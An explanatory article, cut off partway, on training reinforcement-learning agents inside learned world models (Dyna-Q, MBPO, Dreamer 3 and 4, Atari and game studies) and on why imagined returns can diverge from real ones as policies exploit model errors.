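# Training AI agents in imagination, and how simulated rewards can diverge from real ones

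## What it means to train an agent in imagination

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score, and adjusts its behaviour to raise that score. When an agent trains in imagination, it learns from hypothetical experience generated by a neural network that has learned how the environment responds to actions. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) uses a strict definition, in which the agent has no contact with the real environment during an update but may collect more data from it between updates. The idea dates from 1990, and robots, game-playing programs and software agents now all learn this way, at least in part.

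### The basic terms, on one example

When a robot arm has to put a cup on a shelf, the state is where the arm, the cup and the shelf are at a given moment and how fast each is moving. The action is what the robot does next, such as a small movement of each joint. The environment, which is everything outside the agent, then moves to a new state and returns a reward, which is a single number. Here the reward could be 1 when the cup comes to rest on the shelf, which ends the attempt, and 0 at every step before that. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the agent chooses an action in each state, and it is the only part of the robot that training changes.

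The aim is not to maximise the next reward but the return, the sum of rewards over a whole course of action, with later rewards usually discounted. Discounting multiplies a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. The return of a policy $\pi$ is then

$$J(\pi) = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t .$$

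With $\gamma = 0.99$, a robot that gets the cup onto the shelf at step 50 earns a return of about 0.61, and one that takes 100 steps earns about 0.37. The discount factor also sets how far ahead the agent looks. The weights $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, called the effective horizon, which is 100 steps at $\gamma = 0.99$. Because the cup may slip on one attempt and not on the next, researchers average the return over many attempts.

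A world model is a learned model that predicts what an environment will do next, given what has happened and the agent's action. For the cup it might be a video model: it takes the last few camera frames and the next joint movement, and generates the frame that should follow. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, a survey, write this as a probability distribution

$$P_\theta(\text{next state, next observation, reward} \mid \text{current state, action}),$$

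where $\theta$ stands for the weights of the network and the vertical bar means "given". State and observation are separate because a camera image leaves things out (whether the cup is full, for one), so a world model usually carries along a summary of the past from which it infers what the current image does not show. Some researchers also use "world model" for predictive knowledge spread through a network that nobody can run forward on its own, as Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, points out. Training in imagination needs the kind that runs.

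Many world models predict the reward, as in the formula above. Where the environment does not supply rewards, a separate learned model, called the reward model, assigns them or evaluates success. *World-Gymnast* (2026), a system that trains robot arms inside a video model, uses a vision-language model for this, which takes both images and text as input. In the cup example, such a model would check whether the generated frames show the cup on the shelf.

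A rollout is a sequence of states, actions and rewards produced by letting a policy act, in the real environment or in a world model. In a real kitchen the arm moves, the camera films, and afterwards somebody has to put the cup back. An imagined rollout typically starts from one real observation. The policy picks an action, the world model generates the next state, the policy picks an action in that generated state, and so on for a set number of steps. After the first step no real observation enters. Each prediction becomes the input to the next one, so a small error early on can grow. (Oh keeps the word "rollout" for imagined sequences and calls real ones trajectories, but many authors use it for both.)

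The same policy now has two returns. Its real return is what it earns in the actual kitchen, and its imagined return is what it earns inside the world model. The return gap is the imagined return minus the real one. In the notation of Timor and colleagues, with $\mathcal{M}$ for the true environment and $\hat{\mathcal{M}}$ for its learned substitute, the gap is

$$J(\pi, \hat{\mathcal{M}}) - J(\pi, \mathcal{M}).$$

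Suppose the policy succeeds in 90 of 100 imagined rollouts and 60 of 100 real attempts. Ignoring discounting, the return gap is 0.3. The world model could cause this gap by generating a cup that stays upright on an edge where a real cup would fall. The reward model could also cause it by counting a cup held just in front of the shelf as a success.

An agent's score in imagination can be higher or lower than its score in reality. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent inside a learned model of a scenario from the video game Doom, where it had to dodge fireballs and its score was the number of time steps it survived. In one version of the model, the agent survived 2086 steps on average. In the actual game it survived 193, slightly fewer than the 210 survived by an agent that moved at random. When the model's predictions were made more random, the learned game became harder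 than the actual one, and an agent trained in it survived 918 steps in imagination and 1092 in reality.

### Replay, planning and hand-written simulators

Three other techniques resemble training in imagination closely enough that people mix them up with it.

Training in imagination differs from replay, in which an agent learns from recordings of real attempts. If a robot has recorded 500 attempts to grip an object, it can go through them repeatedly and update its policy each time, but the recordings cannot show what would have happened if the gripper had closed a centimetre lower. A world model can predict that outcome. In the simplest systems, the difference almost disappears. *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, describes an agent whose model is a lookup table. The table returns the last observed result of each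 action, and the agent never queries it about an action it has not tried. A neural network generalises, so it can predict the outcome of a grip that no robot has ever attempted. This makes imagined training more useful than replay, but it can also cause the training to go badly wrong.

A robot can also use the same world model to plan as it acts. It generates possible futures for several candidate movements, executes the best movement, and plans again from the next real camera image. This doesn't change the policy. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) distinguishes this use from training on imagined rollouts, and Dong, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Embodied Agents*, class a model consulted during a decision as a tool rather than an environment. A wrong prediction during planning can ruin one decision, possibly an important one, but the next plan starts from a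 new observation. If the policy trains on a wrong prediction, the error affects its weights and can distort what the robot does in every similar situation afterwards.

Engineers have long trained robot policies in physics simulators, which are programs that compute motion and contact from equations. A policy trained in one also gains experience that never happened in the real world, and its rollouts, resets and parallel copies work much as they do in a world model. The difference is that people specify a physics engine's dynamics by hand, and comparison with a real robot can only tune the parameters of that fixed design, whereas a learned simulator can absorb new real data directly, as *Rollback* (2026) notes. However, Dong and colleagues observe that a learned simulator can simulate only what its data covers, and that its state is implicit, so no variable holds the position of a cup, for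 example.

Hand-written simulators also have errors, sometimes serious ones, but the people who wrote them chose the simplifications and can usually list them. A learned simulator's errors are unknown in advance because they depend on what its training data happened to contain and how the network generalized beyond it.

Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, examined a published world model for a four-legged robot called ANYmal D. The recording released with the model contains 200 seconds of trotting and no falls. A network that learns from this recording alone has no example of falling, so in imagined training its own predictions determine what happens in a fall. Singh briefly retrained 18 copies of the released model on data from the physics simulator later used to test the policies. All 18 predicted that simulator's motion better than the original did, both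 one step and eight steps ahead. Policies trained in the original could walk, but 13 of the 18 copies produced policies that failed. A more accurate world model can therefore be a worse place to train a policy. The audit covered one robot with one gait on flat ground, and the policies were tested in a physics simulator that Singh built, not on hardware, so the proportion of failures should not be generalized to other systems.

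### Why researchers do it anyway

Real trials are the bottleneck in training robots. Reinforcement learning on physical robots is often slow, expensive, hard to reset and potentially unsafe, according to *World Model for Robot Learning*, and the usual alternative, copying human demonstrations, is only as good as the demonstrations and teaches the robot little about failure. A world model can be reset without anyone moving objects back into place, and it can run many trials in parallel. The system that Singh audited trains its policies in 4,096 imagined environments at once, for 100 steps (two seconds) each, so a single update draws on more than two hours of imagined walking.

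Imagination can also supply rare situations. *World-Gymnast* needs only one starting image per rollout, so its developers could add distracting objects to that image or change the written instruction, and train the robot on situations it had never faced. Both changes improved the real robot's performance. A model of how cups, arms and shelves behave also does not depend on the task, so, as Oh points out, one can keep the dynamics, define a new reward, and train the robot to put the cup in the sink instead. According to the survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), all of these benefits depend on whether the learned simulator preserves the causal effects of the robot's actions. A model in which the cup ends up on the shelf whatever the gripper does is useless for training, however realistic its images look.

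The central problem is that a world model is only approximately right, but training increases the return it predicts whether or not the prediction is correct. A policy can therefore improve steadily inside the model while getting no better, or even worse, at the real task. When a policy gains by taking advantage of the model's errors, researchers call this model exploitation.

For this reason *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), another survey, recommends judging learned environments not only by how their videos look but also by whether policies rank in the same order in them as in reality, and whether training in them leads to real improvement. Both tests need real robots. Grounding is the general term for training's dependence on observations and outcomes from the real environment. For the cup, grounding includes the recordings the world model learned from, the camera image that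 starts each rollout, and the real attempts that show where the cup ends up.

How much an agent acts in the real environment can determine which of its model's errors it discovers. *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods* describes agents that learn to cross a maze by walking through it and training on a model between steps. When the experimenters block the short path, the model is too optimistic. The agents head for the path, find it closed, and after some wandering learn the other route. If they had trained only on the model, they would not have noticed the change. When the experimenters instead open a new shortcut, the model is too pessimistic, and two of the three agents never find the shortcut. The more they train on the model, the less likely they are to try it. The third agent finds it because it earns a bonus for actions it has not tried in a long time.

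### From Dyna to video and language models

The main steps, in order:

- 1990: Sutton (1990), in *Integrated Architectures for Learning, Planning, and Reacting Based on Approximating Dynamic Programming*, presents Dyna, an agent design that learns from real steps and from hypothetical ones generated by a learned model. In Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, a summary of the results, an agent with 100 hypothetical steps for every real one generally finds the best path through a small maze by its fourth trip.
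- 2018: Ha and Schmidhuber train an agent entirely inside a neural network's version of a video game and move it to the actual game. Schmidhuber had proposed controllers with a built-in world model as early as 1990.
- 2024: OpenAI's Sora brings large-scale video generation into the field, and researchers argue over whether such a system counts as a world model at all.
- 2025: Dreamer 3 learns many different control tasks with a single configuration, and Dreamer 4 extends the approach to long tasks learned from recorded data.
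- 2025 and 2026: several groups, which *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) surveys, place vision-language-action policies (networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements) inside learned simulators, many of them video models, for further training.

Language models have since become world models for software agents. The environment is a website, a command line or a customer, and the language model generates the text the agent would get back after each action.

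## How imagined rollouts become policy updates

Whether the agent is a robot arm or a game player, training in imagination repeats one cycle:

1. The policy acts in the real environment, and the training program stores every state, action, reward and next state in a replay buffer.
2. The program fits the world model to the buffer, so that its predictions match what actually followed each action.
3. It chooses starting states for the imagined rollouts, usually by drawing recorded states at random.
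4. It generates a rollout from each starting state by letting the current policy act in the world model.
5. A learned predictor assigns a reward to each imagined step.
6. The program adjusts the policy so that actions followed by high imagined returns become more likely.
7. The updated policy goes back to the real environment and collects new data, some of it from situations that the old policy never reached.

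The saving in real data comes from running the imagined part of the cycle many times for each real step.

*Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) points out that recorded data both determine where the world model is accurate and supply the starting states for rollouts. The current policy chooses the imagined actions, whereas the buffer mostly holds actions from older versions. This gives the policy feedback on its present behaviour, but it is risky because the further a rollout runs, the less its states may resemble the recorded ones.

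Rollouts are usually much shorter than the task, so the program also needs a value function, which estimates the rewards that would come after the last imagined step. The three designs below, Dyna-Q, MBPO and Dreamer, all have one but differ in how many imagined steps they run before relying on it.

### Dyna-Q: one real step, then many imagined ones

Dyna-Q is the best-known version of Sutton's Dyna design, and it needs no neural network. It keeps a table of values $Q(s,a)$, each an estimate of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing well afterwards. The policy follows directly from the table: take the action with the highest value, and now and then a random one. After a real step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, the program applies the update rule

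$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\right].$$

The part in brackets is the difference between the value estimated from this step and the value currently in the table. The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that difference to correct. The program then records in its model that action $a$ in state $s$ led to $r$ and $s'$. Finally, it draws $n$ state-action pairs at random from those the agent has already tried, looks up the outcome of each in the model, and applies the same rule to them.

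A grid of nine cells is enough to show the effect.

| A | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| D | E | F |
| G | H | Goal |

The agent starts at A and earns a reward of 1 for entering the goal and 0 for every other move. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9, let all values start at 0, and let $\alpha$ be 1, so that each update replaces the old value. On its first trip, the agent wanders from A through B, E, D, G and H, and enters the goal on its sixth move.

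The six real updates change only the value of moving right from H, which rises from 0 to 1. The other values stay at 0 because each earlier move led to a cell whose value was still 0. Without a model, a second trip along the same route would raise the value at G, a third would raise the value at D, and the reward would affect the choice at A only after the sixth trip.

The model lets the agent carry the reward back along the route without walking it again. When the program draws "right from G", the rule gives 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. "Down from D" then gives 0.81, and so on back to A, which gets 0.59. The draws are random, so they won't come in this order, and many will change nothing. At each stage, only one of the six recorded pairs carries the value back another cell, so a stage takes six draws on average and all five take 30. If the program makes 50 imagined updates after the final move, the chance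 that the reward reaches A before the second trip is about 94%.

Suppose that on the second trip the agent reaches E and happens to move down, which leads straight to H. That one real step gives the new action a value of 0.9, higher than the 0.73 for moving left. Further imagined updates then raise the values at B and A, even though the agent is in neither cell.

| Cell and action | After the first real trip | After imagined updates | After trying "down" at E, with more imagined updates |
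|---|---|---|---|
| A, right | 0 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| B, down | 0 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| E, left | 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| E, down | untried | untried | 0.90 |
| D, down | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| G, right | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| H, right | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In Dyna-Q, every reward and next state in an imagined update is copied from real experience, and only the return to that cell is imagined. The model can still be wrong if the same move sometimes leads elsewhere or if the environment changes, as in the maze with the blocked path.

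### MBPO: short branches from real states

A robot almost never receives exactly the same sensor readings twice, so a lookup table is of little use. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) instead used neural networks in a method called model-based policy optimization (MBPO). They tested it on simulated bodies in the MuJoCo physics engine, so "real" steps here are steps in that engine.

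The world model is a group of seven networks. Given a state and an action, each network outputs a mean and a variance for the next state and the reward. Each network learns from a different random resample of the buffer, so their predictions tend to differ where data are scarce. At every imagined step, the program picks one of the seven at random to predict the next state and reward.

MBPO's main idea is to start each imagined rollout from a recorded state, drawn from anywhere in the buffer, such as a one-legged robot in mid-hop. The current policy then acts in the model for only $k$ steps. Janner and colleagues call this a branched rollout, and they note that the original Dyna amounts to the case $k=1$. Several earlier methods started each imagined rollout where the task begins, so the policy could practise the 700th step of a 1,000-step task only after the model had predicted the previous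 699 steps, with errors building up along the way.

For each real step, the program generates 400 such rollouts and makes between 20 and 40 policy updates. On the one-legged Hopper, the rollout length $k$ stays at 1 for the first 20,000 real steps, then grows gradually to 15 by step 100,000. On other tasks it stays at 1 or rises to 25. The program therefore generates 400 imagined steps per real step at the start, and 6,000 on Hopper by the end.

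The policy updates come from soft actor-critic (SAC), an existing method that normally learns from real data. It trains one network to estimate $Q(s,a)$, with a rule similar in spirit to Dyna-Q's, and a second network, the policy, to minimise

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\exp\{Q(s,\cdot) - V(s)\}\big)\right].$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much two probability distributions differ, and $V(s)$ scales the second one. The policy moves towards a distribution in which better actions are more likely but every action keeps some probability. If one action's $Q$ value is 1 higher than another's, it gets about 2.7 times the probability. In MBPO, the states $s$ in this formula come from imagined rollouts. Even a rollout of one or two steps can help the policy account for much later rewards, because $Q$ updates pass the value of those rewards back from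 state to state, as in the grid.

In 2019, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps on Ant, a four-legged body, as SAC alone did after 3 million. MBPO needed the equivalent of 14 minutes of simulated time to learn Hopper and 40 to learn a two-legged walker. To test whether its advantage came simply from making more updates per real step, Janner and colleagues ran SAC on Hopper with equally many updates and no imagined data. SAC learned slightly faster than usual but still far more slowly than MBPO.

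On Hopper, keeping the rollout length $k$ at 1 throughout training retained much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse than short ones, even though the model was accurate enough to produce them, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to learn from. With short rollouts, a trained Hopper policy's returns in the model and in MuJoCo were highly correlated. Across the tasks, the model tended to underestimate returns, which makes the return gap negative. This is encouraging for short rollouts, but it may not hold for longer ones.

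MBPO uses more computation to reduce the number of real steps an agent needs. *Maximum Entropy Model Rollouts* (2020) reports that it needs 2.5 to 5 times as many policy updates as SAC, plus a large number of model rollouts, which slows training considerably. The extra computation may be well worth it for a walking robot that breaks when it falls, but may not be for a video game that runs thousands of times faster than real time.

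MBPO uses real data to fit its seven networks and to choose the starting states for imagined rollouts. In the published algorithm, the policy then updates only on imagined steps, with predicted rewards. With a rollout length of $k=1$, every imagined step starts from a state that actually occurred, but at $k=15$ only one in fifteen does.

### Dreamer 3: learning from compressed states

MBPO's test bodies report a modest list of joint positions and speeds. Predicting camera images step by step is much more expensive, and most of the pixels don't matter to the policy. The Dreamer line of agents avoids this by running its rollouts in a compressed description of the situation, called a latent state. In Dreamer 3, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, describe, the latent state has two parts:

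$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t), \qquad \hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t).$$

The first part, $h_t$, is a running memory of everything so far. The second, $z_t$, encodes the current image $x_t$. In imagination there is no image, so another network, $p$, predicts the encoding from $h_t$ alone, and its prediction $\hat z_t$ replaces $z_t$. Other networks predict the reward and whether the episode continues.

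Training pulls the guess towards the encoding of the real image and, with a tenth of the weight, makes the encoding easier to guess. Without safeguards, this could produce an encoding that is perfectly predictable because it contains no information. To prevent this, the program stops pulling the guess and encoding together once they are close enough, and it requires a decoder to reconstruct the image from the latent state. The decoder isn't needed during imagined training.

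Two more networks learn from the imagined rollouts. The actor is the policy, and the critic is the value function, which estimates the return from each latent state if the actor carries on as it does now. Starting from recorded data, the actor and the world model generate rollouts of only 16 steps. The discount factor is 0.997, which gives an effective horizon of 333 steps, so the first 16 steps carry less than 5% of the total weight on future rewards. Nearly everything the actor tries to maximise therefore lies beyond the end of the rollout, where only the critic estimates it. If a reward is 200 steps away, no single rollout will reach it. The critic has to learn that states just before the reward are valuable, then that the states leading to those are, and so on back.

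The program combines imagined rewards and critic estimates in a quantity called the λ-return. The calculation runs backwards. At the last imagined state, the λ-return is simply the critic's estimate $v$ for that state. At each earlier state it is

$$R_t^\lambda = r_t + \gamma c_t\left[\lambda R_{t+1}^\lambda + (1-\lambda)\,v_{t+1}\right].$$

Here $c_t$ is 0 if the episode ends at that step and 1 otherwise. The Dreamer papers print $v_t$ inside the bracket, but this version uses the usual textbook index to make it clearer that the term stands for what comes next. With $\lambda = 0$, the formula uses the critic's estimate after one imagined step, while with $\lambda = 1$ it adds up all the imagined rewards and uses the critic's estimate only at the end.

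In a three-state rollout, a robot moves a cup towards a shelf and has not yet earned a reward. The critic's estimates for the three states are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8. With no discounting and $\lambda = 0.5$, the λ-return is 0.8 at the third state, 0.8 at the second, and 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65 at the first. This is 0.05 above the critic's estimate for the first state, so the first action turned out slightly better than expected. With $\lambda = 0$, the λ-return at the first state would have been 0.5, and the same action would have looked worse than expected.

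The difference between the λ-return and the critic's estimate, called the advantage, drives the actor's update. Dreamer 3 minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_t \left[\frac{R_t^\lambda - v_t}{\max(1,S)}\,\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) + \eta\, \mathrm{H}[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)]\right],$$

which makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. $S$ is the spread between low and high returns, so that a game scored in thousands doesn't need different settings from one scored in ones. The last term rewards the actor for keeping some randomness ($\mathrm{H}$ is entropy, and $\eta$ is only 0.0003).

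The critic learns to predict the λ-returns, which are calculated partly from its own estimates, so estimates that are too high can reinforce one another for a while. Dreamer 3 therefore also trains the critic on recorded sequences with real rewards, at 0.3 times the weight of the imagined ones. Real data trains the world model and the critic and provides the starting states for imagined rollouts, but it never updates the actor directly. The actor also keeps acting in the real environment, so an action that works only in imagination will fail there, and the world model can learn from the recording.

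With one set of settings, Dreamer 3 matched or beat specialised methods on more than 150 tasks. It learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without any human examples. Collecting a diamond involves a chain of 12 items, from wood to an iron pickaxe to the diamond, and takes experienced players about 20 minutes. All ten training runs found diamonds within 100 million steps, although single-command crafting and faster-breaking blocks made the task easier. In separate tests on two tasks, more updates per step and a larger model each reduced the number of real steps the agent needed, so computation replaced some real experience, as it did with MBPO.

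### Dreamer 4: no return to the environment

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that skips the last step of the cycle and never acts in Minecraft while it learns. Its only data are 2,541 hours of recordings of paid players using a mouse and keyboard, and the researchers set aside a tenth of these for evaluation. Dreamer 4 also lacks Dreamer 3's crafting commands, so it has to drag items around on screen as a person would.

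Training has three phases. In the first, a large transformer (the type of network behind language models) learns to predict the next video frame from past frames and actions. In the second, the same network learns to imitate the players' actions on 20 tasks, such as "mine iron ore", and to predict the reward for completing each one. In the third, imagined rollouts start from moments in the recordings, the reward predictor scores them, and the program updates only two small parts of the network, the policy and the value estimate.

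In the first two phases, the researchers took two steps to avoid overly favourable predictions. They oversampled clips of players completing tasks for imitation, but did not use these clips to train the video prediction, because a model that learns mostly from successes will generate too many of them. They also blocked the part of the network that predicts frames from reading which task the agent is working on. Otherwise it could learn that a diamond tends to appear when the task is "mine a diamond".

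The policy update differs from Dreamer 3's as well. The program sorts imagined states into a set $\mathcal{D}^+$, where the advantage is zero or more, and a set $\mathcal{D}^-$, where it is negative. It then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1-\alpha}{|\mathcal{D}^-|}\sum_{\mathcal{D}^-} \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid s) - \frac{\alpha}{|\mathcal{D}^+|}\sum_{\mathcal{D}^+} \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid s) + \frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{prior}}\right].$$

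The first two terms make bad actions less likely and good ones more likely, with equal weight on each set ($\alpha = 0.5$). The size of the advantage doesn't affect the update, so a wildly overestimated return changes the policy no more than a slightly positive one. The last term, with $\beta = 0.3$, keeps the policy close to $\pi_{\text{prior}}$, a frozen copy of the imitation policy. This constraint matters more here than in Dreamer 3 because no new recording will show that an imagined success was false.

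To evaluate the result, the researchers ran 1,000 hour-long episodes, each starting in a new random world with an empty inventory. The table gives the percentage of episodes that reached each milestone and the average time, in minutes, that those episodes took to reach it. "Before" is Dreamer 4 after the imitation phase, and "after" is the same agent with imagined training added. "Imitation only" is an agent that learned to copy players without a world model.

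| Milestone | Imitation only (%) | Before (%) | After (%) | Minutes before | Minutes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 97.3 | 99.6 | 99.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Planks | 95.7 | 99.6 | 98.9 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Stick | 95.0 | 98.9 | 98.7 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Crafting table | 93.5 | 99.1 | 98.5 | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 86.5 | 97.3 | 96.6 | 5.7 | 5.0 |
| Cobblestone | 83.9 | 97.2 | 95.9 | 6.7 | 5.6 |
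| Stone pickaxe | 53.8 | 89.4 | 90.1 | 8.9 | 6.7 |
| Iron ore | 26.5 | 62.9 | 66.7 | 14.3 | 9.9 |
| Furnace | 16.2 | 51.1 | 58.1 | 16.1 | 11.0 |
| Iron ingot | 4.3 | 27.8 | 39.5 | 17.2 | 12.4 |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.6 | 16.9 | 29.0 | 17.0 | 13.3 |
| Diamond | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 | – | 20.7 |

Only the comparison of "before" with "after" isolates the effect of imagined training. The training makes no real difference to the early milestones, which the agent already reached in almost every episode. Its effect grows with difficulty, and the agent gets the iron pickaxe in 290 of 1,000 episodes, up from 169. The agent also reaches every milestone faster. The diamond result attracted the most attention, but the agent got a diamond in only seven episodes after imagined training and none before, so the pickaxe result is much better evidence.

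A good part of the improvement comes from learning to predict video, which raised the success rate for obtaining an iron pickaxe from 0.6% to 16.9% before any imagined training. An imitation agent built on Gemma 3, a general vision-language model with far more pretraining, reached 11.2%. What the network learns about Minecraft by predicting frames is evidently useful for acting too.

During evaluation, the agent also follows a fixed sequence of 25 instructions, such as mining ten logs and crafting planks, in an order set by people. At 20 actions per second, its effective horizon of 333 steps covers about 17 seconds, while getting a diamond takes around 20 minutes. Imagined training improved the agent's performance on the individual stages.

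To test Dreamer 4's world model, a human player tried 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or rowing a boat, and completed 14. In Oasis, an earlier Minecraft model, the player completed five. After the player had placed a few blocks, Oasis tended to generate the rest of a large structure unprompted. A policy trained in such a model might well learn to place a few blocks and stop. Dreamer 4's model retains only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the inventory sometimes change for no reason. Hafner and colleagues report the agent's success rates in the actual game but not inside the model, so the size of Dreamer 4's return gap is unknown.

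### Bigger world models on Atari

Dreamer 3 did better with larger models, but it collected new data as it trained. When the data are fixed, as they were for Dreamer 4, a larger world model might just memorise them. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (Kim, 2026) tested this on 26 Atari games, with about two hours of recorded play for each.

The recordings came from expert policies that Kim had trained in the actual games. At first, random actions replaced most of the expert's, and their share fell as the recording went on. Random play alone would never reach the later levels of many games, and a world model trained only on expert play would have no examples of mistakes, so it would typically fail as soon as the learning policy made one.

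Kim trained separate world models for each game, with about 6 million to 300 million parameters, and measured their prediction error on recordings held out from training. In 12 games, including Assault and Boxing, the error fell as the models got bigger. In six, including Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, it rose beyond a certain size. In another six, a small model did as well as a large one, and in Pong and Q*bert the error rose with size and then fell again. So no rule about model size is reliable for models trained on a single game with fixed data.

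Training one model on all 26 games at once removed this problem. Once the joint model was large enough to fit its training data, making it larger never made it worse in any game. The variety of games seems to prevent it from memorising any one of them. But in all four games Kim compared, a joint model predicted less accurately than a single-game model with the same number of layers.

Policies trained entirely inside the best single-game models reached a median score of 0.770 in the actual games, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the expert. They beat the expert in Amidar, Gopher and Seaquest. The two hours of experience came from experts that had needed hundreds of millions of steps in the real games, so these results don't show that two hours are enough to learn an Atari game from scratch.

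Kim also tested whether a more accurate world model produces a better policy. It did in three of the four games and made no difference in the fourth, where small models are already sufficient. In Singh's audit of the walking robot, by contrast, more accurate models produced policies that fell over. The data probably explain the difference. Singh's released recording contained no falls, while Kim deliberately recorded mistakes, so held-out error on Atari was measured on some of the situations that a learning policy gets into.

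Scores also tended to be higher in games where the separately trained reward predictor was more accurate, though the correlation was moderate (0.41). Some of the missing 23% may therefore come from wrong rewards rather than wrong predictions of the game. Kim trained policies only in the single-game models, so we don't yet know whether the joint model's steadier scaling also leads to better policies.

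## How policies come to exploit errors in their own model

Small errors in a world model often make the policy only slightly worse, but sometimes they leave it worse than one that acts at random. Three things work together to cause this. Errors grow because the world model's predictions become its next inputs. The policy changes during training and reaches situations that the recorded data don't cover. And because training raises the imagined return, it reinforces any behaviour that the model predicts too high a reward for, whether or not the behaviour works.

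### Small errors grow when predictions become inputs

How fast errors grow during a rollout depends on how much the environment dampens or amplifies small differences. A ball in a bowl settles at the bottom wherever it starts, so an early error in its predicted position fades. If the model is predicting a pencil balanced on its tip, an error too small to see can make it predict a fall in the wrong direction.

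Suppose each prediction adds an error of at most $\epsilon$, and the environment multiplies any existing difference by at most $L$ per step. After $H$ steps, the error is at most

$$\epsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{H-1}) = \epsilon\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1},$$

which is the growth rate that the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives for this problem. Let $\epsilon$ be one millimetre. With $L = 0.9$, as for the ball, the error never exceeds 10 millimetres, however long the rollout. With $L = 1$ it can reach 50 millimetres after 50 steps. With $L = 1.1$, as for the pencil, it can reach 32 millimetres after 15 steps and more than a metre after 50.

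Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, tested how stability affects prediction error, using an artificial system with three state variables and a single number that set its stability. When the system was stable, the error soon settled at a constant level. As they moved the system towards instability, accuracy fell quickly, and for unstable systems the errors grew too fast to compute or plot. They also varied the data, the type of network and the training method, and tested simulated robots. The system's own dynamics had the strongest effect on long-range error. Model errors therefore compound in some environments but not all. Walking and balancing are closer to the unstable systems, which is probably one reason why MBPO's 500-step rollouts on the one-legged Hopper were too inaccurate to learn from.

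Compounding errors make long rollouts unreliable, but they don't consistently push predicted returns up or down. An imagined robot can drift into a fall that would not really have happened as easily as it can drift into a false success. In MBPO, the model's returns were mostly too low. After enough steps, compounding errors also leave the model predicting from states that no sensor ever recorded, even if the policy is the same one that collected the data.

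### The improving policy leaves the data behind

The policy being trained usually differs from the one that collected the world model's training data, because training keeps changing it. It drifts towards states and actions on which the world model had little or no training data, which researchers call distribution shift.

Machine learning researchers usually check a model by testing its predictions on data held out from training. Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018) explain in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* that this isn't enough when the model is used to train a policy. Accuracy on held-out data is only evidence of accuracy in similar situations, and policy training steers the agent towards the situations where data are scarce and the model is inaccurate.

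Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, measured how large the effect can be in a battle-arena game. Two teams of five heroes fight over three lanes, each trying to destroy the other's towers and finally its base. Kieto's world model tracks all 206 units in the game. It first learned mainly from 2,000 recorded games played by the network that ships with the game, scripted bots and random policies. On this data, the model predicted tower falls at the right overall rate.

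Kieto then trained a policy inside the model, recorded 100 real games of the final policy, and used them to test the original world model. The model predicted 1.79 times as many tower falls as happened, and only 29% of the predicted falls were correct. The table compares the errors of the original model, a version retrained on the policy's own recent games, and a rule that predicts no change, all after 200 ticks (the game's time steps) without any real observation.

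| Predictor | Error in hero position (cells) | Error in hero health | Error in tower health | Predicted tower falls per real one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original world model | 22.8 | 127.5 | 87.0 | 1.79 |
| Retrained world model | 9.7 | 69.4 | 42.7 | 1.16 |
| "Nothing changes" | 28.5 | 104.9 | 48.8 | – |

The original model predicted the health of heroes and towers less accurately than simply assuming it would not change. Retraining with the policy's games corrected most of this, so the errors came mainly from missing data rather than from a network too small to represent the game. The problem did not show up in the model's accuracy on its original recordings.

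### Training selects for errors in the policy's favour

An imagined return is the real return plus an error, and a policy update cannot separate the two. The arithmetic is easiest to follow if we treat training as a single choice among finished policies.

Suppose 100 candidate policies have real returns that follow a normal distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 1, so most fall between 8 and 12. The world model's estimate of each policy's return, called the imagined return, has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The program picks the policy with the highest imagined return.

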